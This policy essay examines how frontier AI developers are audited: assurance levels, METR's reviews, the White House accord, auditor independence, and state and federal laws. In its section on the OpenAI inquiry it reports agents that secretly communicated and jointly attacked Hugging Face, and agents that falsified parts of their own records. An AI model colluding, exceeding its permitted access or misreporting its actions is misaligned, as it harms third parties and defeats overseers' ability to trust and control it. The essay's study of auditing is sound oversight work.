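AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which could be defined as companies that, in the past year, have produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Their models have the newest and least understood abilities, so a mistaken audit could do more harm. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself and examines more than one system. The price would hardly matter to a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

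The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. At the two lower levels, the auditor assumes that the company isn't trying to deceive it. These audits are a good way to find carelessness, but they can't reassure someone who suspects the company of lying. Nobody can yet carry out an audit that would reassure that person.

A high level also doesn't mean a company is safe, because an AAL-3 auditor could conclude with great confidence that the company's safeguards are very poor. The levels don't supply the missing pass mark, so an auditor mostly has to judge a company against its own promises and fairly general laws.

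#### Access to training data

At AAL-1, the auditor sees none of the training data. The developer provides written statements about how it trained the model, but the auditor might learn little more from them than from the public summaries.

At AAL-2, the auditor gets subsets of the data and samples of the training logs. As with the spot checks described earlier, a few hundred random pieces would probably reveal a problem that affects 1% of the data. But the proposal doesn't specify who picks the subsets, and if the developer does, it can leave out anything embarrassing.

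The auditor gets the full training data only at AAL-3, along with cryptographic records that link it to the model. AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs and hardware checks, which would make it much harder to train on a second, secret dataset. So even if every leading developer met the near-term goal, an auditor couldn't rule out that the data contained a particular book or a few hundred planted documents.

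### METR's reviews at Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was one of the first audits that Brundage and colleagues place at AAL-1. Anthropic's report had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

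For the 2025 review, METR studied Anthropic's methods, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. It also saw the unredacted report, so, as Brundage and colleagues point out, it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Readers of the public version can't judge this for themselves or check METR's judgement, because they haven't seen the redacted passages.

People can easily overestimate how much a review like this covers. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report examined the section on automated research. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long and, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, covers misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developer didn't intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who examined only one of these subjects could say little about the other two, but someone who heard that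 the report had passed an outside review might assume the review covered all three.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They worked together to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

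OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the inquiry, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI set the range of dates it covered. The inquiry didn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the company's planned fixes were good enough. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its agents' reasoning and actions more closely, but METR didn't assess those changes.

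Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. When their draft reports pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. That was too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. They also had no access to the main model involved.

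In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record. METR saw only small cases but couldn't rule out others that were harder to spot. Auditors in other industries worry that a company's staff may falsify its records, and AI auditors also have to consider whether the AI has done so.

#### Who paid

METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. Even excluding salaries, that amount is within the estimated price range for an entire AAL-1 audit. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, notes that METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR could have avoided this by using another company's model, but OpenAI would probably have objected to sending its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

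OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

METR admits in a footnote that some of its "judgment calls" during drafting and editing were affected by worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing the pressure. But readers can't know how the report would have differed if METR hadn't needed to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

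One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blames OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and wants investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, has. The board can legally demand evidence, but METR had no such power. Airlines and manufacturers help the board establish the facts, but it does the final analysis and writes its conclusions without them.

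### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to do four things:

1. set up "robust internal controls" to monitor their models
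2. have an internal team deal with the risks it finds
3. bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work
4. have an independent committee of the board oversee the findings and the company's response

The accord is only "morally binding", so a company that ignores it may face criticism from the White House but breaks no law. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, haven't signed it.

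The accord doesn't define a qualified auditor. Desai points out that it also doesn't say what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm could gain from stricter rules, but this is a serious gap. One company could give a team of specialists six months and grey-box access, while another paid a consultant to read its policies for a week, and both would have kept their promise. The commitments are about controls on models' behaviour, so an auditor could do everything the accord calls for without looking at any training data.

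The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
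| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls; try to convene an independent committee of its board to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). This sounds like a response to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

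The deadlines require each company to hire its auditor up to a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an audit needs criteria before it begins. An auditor that starts in early January might therefore have to wait, or might help write the standards. If it helped, it would later be judging its own work, one of the conflicts of interest that Desai warns about.

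Auditors also have no deadline to finish once a company hires them. An AAL-1 audit might produce results by spring, but the deadlines don't require a company to choose that level or to publish the findings.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as companies in many other industries do. The danger is that an auditor will be too lenient with a client to avoid losing it.

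Credit ratings provide unusually clear evidence of this. The rating agency Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while its rival S&P continued to charge investors until 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors were paying S&P, but rose to match them once companies were paying. The increase came in bonds where S&P had a stronger motive to please the client, such as those with larger expected fees.

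Frontier AI auditors may find it even harder to stand up to a client because there are so few clients. Rules for financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that a specialist in frontier AI could always stay under those limits.

Turning down fees helps auditors stay independent but doesn't guarantee it. METR took no money from OpenAI and still worried about losing access. People at the auditors and the companies also know each other. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the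 existing evaluation groups too close to the companies.

#### Pooled funding and assigned auditors

One remedy is for developers to pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. At $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of all six signatories would cost $6 million, much less than the £66 million a year that the UK AI Security Institute receives. Insurers or business customers could pay the auditors instead.

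Pooled funding won't help much if the company still chooses its auditor, because auditors would still compete to be agreeable. The remedy also requires a third party to assign auditors.

In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust. Independent teams sent by the researchers measured again and found that 59% did.

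For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Measuring soot is also far easier than judging an AI company, since a second team can measure the same chimney, while two competent and honest auditors might disagree about whether a model is misaligned. Rechecking would still help with simpler matters, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it reported.

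Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a specific way to pay auditors, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The accord's deadline for companies to hire their own auditors is December 31, 2026. The next section covers California's criteria for auditors and proposals for bodies that would assign them.

#### The right to publish

Even an auditor with no financial ties to the company can't warn the public if its contract lets the company block the report. Companies have good reasons to remove some details, such as a working attack or a user's private conversations. A contract could limit redactions to a short list of such details, send disputes to an arbitrator, and guarantee that the auditor can publish its overall conclusion.

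METR's statement about redactions is a weaker version of this. It lets METR warn readers if something important is missing, but doesn't give METR the right to publish the missing material. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, also covers disclosure of conflicts of interest and limits on access and publication.

Auditors also need a way to respond when a company refuses access. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence have to say so in a qualified opinion, or decline to give an opinion at all. Investors notice, so companies have a strong reason to cooperate. Auditors of AI developers could also qualify or withhold their opinions when they can't get enough evidence.

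Publication rights would be the easiest of these remedies to adopt, because a single developer could include them in its next audit contract. Pooled funding and assignment need a new institution, or at least an agreement between rival developers.

### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but it is a government body and doesn't work for hire.

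The accord's signatories therefore have four weeks to hire auditors from a very small field. Large accounting and security firms could supply more people. They know how to check whether staff follow a procedure, but few of their employees could tell whether a model was deliberately doing badly on a test. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of expertise under a lead auditor who hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit. They also suggest training academics to do some of the work.

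If demand grows faster than the number of competent auditors, companies may buy quick, shallow audits. Such a shortage also makes independence harder to achieve. Assigning auditors at random does little to protect independence if only three groups are qualified. Many of the best-qualified people used to work for developers or still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members do so if they disclosed it.

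Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. Competitors have the expertise to do this, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems in 2025. But a competitor may want to make its rival look bad or learn its secrets, and two companies that review each other might agree to be lenient.

#### The EU's code of practice

The EU has gone further than the US in requiring outside evaluation, although it also relies on a voluntary code. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety section promise to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, including after release. When Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper, many developers had signed the code, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

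The code's two main exceptions let a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

The developer also chooses the evaluator, so the code doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The code requires an evaluation of the model, which is narrower than an audit of the company. An evaluator could meet this requirement without finding out how the developer protects its weights or what it does with unreleased models.

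The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator is understandable, since the shortage of qualified evaluators shouldn't keep a model off the market. But the exception also gives developers a reason not to look hard. The AI Office has already asked some developers what access they give outside evaluators. If it also published a list of evaluators it considers qualified, developers would find it much harder to claim they couldn't find one.

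## Laws and proposals for approving auditors and certifying models

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. SB 813 has the state designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk, and AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor, but a law Illinois passed in July does. Members of Congress have also drafted bills that would let the government keep a dangerous model off the market.

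### What SB 813 does

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what an auditor must show to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) and the grounds for revoking that status. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess an AI system's risks, whether they have enough technical experts, and how they handle conflicts of interest.

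SB 813 is close to accreditation, because the state vouches for the assessor. But it has no equivalent of the safety standard, the product mark or the purchasing rule that give OSHA's approval of laboratories its force.

An IVO may take money from the company it assesses, at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The IVO can't depend on the company for its operations or management, and the company can't control its conclusions. These rules would prevent a bonus for a clean report. They do much less about the problem credit rating agencies had, because the client still chooses the IVO and can hire a different one next year if it dislikes a report. The law also doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income may come from one client. The agency will also have to decide how to treat payments in kind, such as the free computing credits METR used at OpenAI.

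Each IVO has to send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding. The law doesn't require the IVO to name its clients or describe its findings in this report.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme "voluntary". The text states that no one has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing, selling or running an AI system in California. The state also has to publish a statement that it isn't endorsing any system.

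An audit could still matter if someone sues over harm from an AI system. The fact that an auditor examined the system under a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If a medical chatbot recommended a fatal dose, the developer could tell the jury that an IVO had audited the chatbot, and the patient's family could reply that the audit never covered drug doses. But SB 813 doesn't require the agency to write its own safety standards, so the two sides might first have to argue about which standards count.

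### What the legislature removed

Earlier versions of SB 813 were much more ambitious:

| Version | Who would approve auditors | What auditors would do | What a company would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | Certify AI models and applications | Protection from most lawsuits over injury or property damage |
| May 2025 | The attorney general | The same | A presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care |
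| July 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Assess systems against published standards | Evidence for use in court |
| Enacted, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Assess risks, using methods they propose themselves | Evidence for use in court |

Under the original bill, a person hurt by a certified system could win a lawsuit only by proving intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer for negligence.

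The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier and couldn't have modified a certifier's plan. Certifiers would have audited their own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, believed that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise.

The bill's author agreed to replace the shield with a weaker protection. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025), courts would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, but a victim could present evidence to the contrary. That presumption isn't in the final law either. Removing it was sensible, because nobody yet knows how to certify that a frontier model is safe, and a certificate based on weak tests would have made it harder for victims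 to win. But without the presumption, companies lost their main reason to want a certificate.

By January 2026 the bill centred instead on a state commission on AI standards (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). In the July version, the commission would have had seven members and written two sets of standards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the minimum standards would have covered compliance with state law. The advanced standards would have covered, among other things, whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate" to its purpose, foreseeable misuse and potential harm.

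A public body would have had to explain what "appropriate" meant, although the word itself set no numerical limit. Under the enacted law, an IVO must be able to assess risks and identify the metrics behind its assessment. It can do both without concluding whether the risk is acceptable, so the final version dropped the part that might have led to a pass mark.

The California Chamber of Commerce had argued, reasonably, that the commission's seven members were too few to know enough about hospitals, banks, power grids and everything else that uses AI. The final law keeps working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies and can help identify existing standards. But the state no longer has a permanent body to turn their advice into standards and update them.

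### A register of auditors by 2029

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open its AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A purely scientific test of what a model can do would probably not count.

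An auditor could be registered without being qualified for a particular audit. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor submits contact details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its procedures, from which it may redact trade secrets. The law requires the people on each audit to have the necessary skills between them, but the agency doesn't have to check this before it issues a registration number. If people file complaints, the agency can investigate and remove the auditor.

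The independence rules are more specific than SB 813's. An auditor can't evaluate a system or control it helped design. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the client in the matter under audit. People working on an audit can't look for a job with the client during it. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months afterwards. Without that ban, an auditor who hopes to work for a developer could assess it leniently and apply for a job once the audit ends.

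AB 1405's best provision may be its requirement that every report state which matters within its scope the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. If a company refused to show its training logs, the refusal would at least be on record. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it.

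Licensed accountants and accounting firms can meet many of these requirements by following their own profession's rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplication, but it also makes the requirements easier for accounting firms to meet than for specialist groups such as METR. The auditors that companies choose under the White House accord will be working two years before the register opens.

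### SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act share the same core requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report on its assessments when it releases a model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

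*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California, but only 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030. The legislature dropped this requirement to answer opponents' concerns and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was removed in later negotiations. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human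 Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal partly to heavy industry influence.

#### How the Illinois audit works

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer in Illinois to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises.

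The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, explains any important deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions where it can. State officials can request the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

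Because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the auditor can check whether they do. This check is useful and doesn't require an agreed standard for safe models, but a developer could pass by following a weak framework. The audit requirement also doesn't cover the law's separate section on incident reports, so an auditor could give a clean opinion without checking whether the company had concealed an incident.

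The maximum penalty for skipping the audit is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. An AAL-2 audit would cost at least $1 million, so paying for the audit instead of the first fine might save a developer little or nothing. Bad publicity will probably matter more to a large company than either sum.

In Illinois, a poor audit doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model. From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers only details such as the developer's addresses, owners and contacts. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework and ask for a fine, though the model may have been in use for months by then.

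### Who sets the standard, picks the auditor and controls release?

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, the draft would license IVOs federally and require each large frontier developer to hire one twice a year. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. A federal centre would review the results and could refer problems to the US attorney general.

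Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three more recent proposals, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which seems to leave the regulator a lot of discretion over what counts as dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to third parties. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

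The main designs differ as follows:

| Law or proposal | Who sets the standard | Who picks the auditor | Does release depend on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The auditor proposes methods; the state judges the auditor | The developer, if it wants an audit | No |
| Illinois' law | Mostly the developer, in its own framework | The developer | No |
| Great American AI Act draft | Congress and the developer's framework; a federal centre sets rules for auditors | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | Not directly; officials can take enforcement action |
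| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard | A federal regulator would oversee evaluations | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | A federal regulator would oversee evaluations | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | A federal regulator | The government, which would send its own evaluators | The government could block a dangerous model |

MONITOR is the closest to the way the FAA approves aircraft. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same comparison in June 2026. He argued that a qualified third party should test frontier models for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the authorities should block or reverse the release of models that fail. Anthropic has spent years on such tests and might pass more easily than its rivals, but it would also have the most to lose from a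 slow regulator.

Anthropic's proposal for a law sets out in detail the auditor's freedom to publish, which most of the bills neglect. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise say what they liked, including about how the developer treated them. Anthropic also suggests pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on one company's fees. If METR had worked under these terms at OpenAI, it would have had less reason to worry about losing access.

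#### An industry regulator

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees US brokers. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. Most brokers must join to do business with the public. Members' fees fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and approves its rules.

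A body like this could hire specialists at industry salaries and update its tests more quickly than a legislature could. The risk is that members would pay for the regulator and help run it. FINRA has missed serious fraud. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that it and its predecessor had received several credible warnings about Allen Stanford years before the authorities stopped his multibillion-dollar fraud. An AI version would need an overseer like the Securities and Exchange Commission, with enough expertise to notice when the industry's rules were too weak. The AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which has thousands, so two or three companies could dominate it.

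#### A clearinghouse

Under all the enacted state laws, a developer that wants or needs an audit chooses its own auditor. An intermediary could collect the fees and choose the auditor instead, as the researchers did for factories in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, has proposed a clearinghouse for AI. If the clearinghouse had both of those powers, auditors would have much less reason to please developers. It would still need a list of competent auditors, which California's IVO criteria might eventually supply.

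#### The UK's roadmap

Under the British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a group of professional bodies and other experts would develop a voluntary code of ethics for auditors, describe the skills they need and prepare for professional certification. The government also promised £11 million for new ways of testing AI. The approach is slow, and developers could still release AI systems without an audit. But a certified profession would help with the shortage of auditors, which a law requiring more audits would make worse.

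### Training data is mostly missing

None of these designs makes training data a main subject of the audit. SB 813 and AB 1405 don't mention it. The Illinois law uses the phrase "trained on a broad data set" only to define a foundation model, and the framework it requires concerns dangerous capabilities, safeguards and security. The main powers in the three federal proposals also concern what models can do.

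Auditors could still get access to the data indirectly. If a developer promised in its framework to filter out texts about biological weapons, the Illinois auditor would need to check the filter and could reasonably ask for samples. If the framework didn't mention filtering, the developer could argue that the data was irrelevant. Government evaluators working inside a company might also ask to see the data.

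California could also use AB 1405 to have training-data summaries checked. AB 2013, which requires developers to publish the summaries, is a state law, so an audit of the records behind a summary would seem to be a covered AI audit under AB 1405. An auditor could check whether the company bought the books it describes as licensed. But AB 2013 doesn't require an audit, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer for one. Adding a short audit requirement to AB 2013 would connect the two laws and give California a check the EU lacks, since the AI Office doesn't compare summaries with the works in the data.

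### Objections to these laws

#### There are no settled standards

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups called today's AI auditing system "virtually non-existent" and argued that it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources. If two auditors use different tests, a model that passes one audit may be less safe than a model that fails the other, and courts won't know how to interpret either result.

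This is a strong objection to certifying models as safe but a weaker one to auditing developers, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it reported or followed its own framework without a standard for safe models. AB 1405 allows for missing standards by requiring auditors to use widely recognised ones only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". In 2024, Anthropic argued that the way to learn which standards worked was to build a prototype.

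TechNet also opposed a version of SB 813 that would have created a commission to write standards, preferring established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. These bodies have more experts, but they can be slow, as the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems show.

#### States will make conflicting rules

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that California's laws would add to a patchwork of regulation while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). TechNet pointed to an IVO bill in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. Virginia is studying whether to license AI auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027 (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

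So far the differences between the laws on frontier developers look manageable. A company can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The Illinois law lets developers comply by following a state-approved federal law that is at least as strict, and SB 813 directs the agency to accept existing audits where practicable. Differences between states' rules for auditors are a greater risk. If five states each required different methods and separate licences, an auditor such as METR might spend more time on applications than on audits.

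A federal law could settle the matter. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Newsom called for national rules. But the three latest federal proposals wouldn't override stronger state laws, so companies would still have to follow those.

#### Large companies may capture the system

Companies have already shaped these laws. Two states dropped audit requirements after industry opposition. The first version of SB 813 was sponsored by a would-be certifier and included a legal shield for certified products. Engineers from AI companies will help identify the standards for approving auditors, who may then examine the engineers' employers.

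Keeping them out would be a mistake, because few other people know how these systems work. The law's requirement to include competitors and safety experts should make it harder for one company to dominate, though competitors can share an interest in easy tests. Publishing the working groups' drafts and the comments on them would help outsiders notice either problem. The law requires a report to the legislature on the groups' findings, but not that much detail.

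OpenAI supported both California bills and the Illinois law, which Anthropic also supported. They might want rules that keep out smaller rivals, but this is less likely in Illinois, because a start-up below the $500 million threshold wouldn't have to pay for an audit.

#### Small companies can't afford it

Cost is a poor argument against auditing the developers that the Illinois law covers, since even a $600,000 audit is about 0.1% of $500 million in revenue. SB 813 is voluntary, although customers or insurers could eventually expect an IVO's report from every supplier, including small ones.

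The revenue threshold could also let a company with little revenue but rich investors train a very dangerous model without an audit. Illinois still requires such a company to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model. A threshold based on computing power or on a model's measured abilities would cover more of these companies, but it might burden a few that could barely pay for an audit.

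Small auditors may have more reason to complain than small developers. AB 1405 requires them to pay a yearly fee and keep records for ten years, with no exemption for a university team or a nonprofit with three employees.

#### A government certifier would face political pressure

The US government already has a centre that tests frontier models, but a change of government can easily alter its priorities. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The next month, the White House's AI Action Plan instructed the Commerce Department to have the centre test whether Chinese models agree with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

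That may be legitimate to test, and the centre's staff can do careful work on subjects politicians choose. But a test report only informs people, whereas a regulator under the MONITOR Act could keep a product off the market. An administration could use that power to delay a company it disliked, approve a friend's model too quickly, or make political opinions part of the test, as China does. Staff who depend on the commerce secretary for their jobs would find it hard to resist such pressure.

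Private auditors are harder for a government to pressure but easier for a client to influence. Governments can still pressure them, though. California can suspend an IVO for conduct that "reasonably calls into question" its integrity, which a hostile official could interpret broadly. A law could help protect a federal certifier from such pressure by giving its head a fixed term, requiring published criteria and written reasons for each decision, and letting companies appeal to a court. Private auditors could also run the tests and publish their results before the government decided. Officials could still overrule the auditors but would have to explain why in public.
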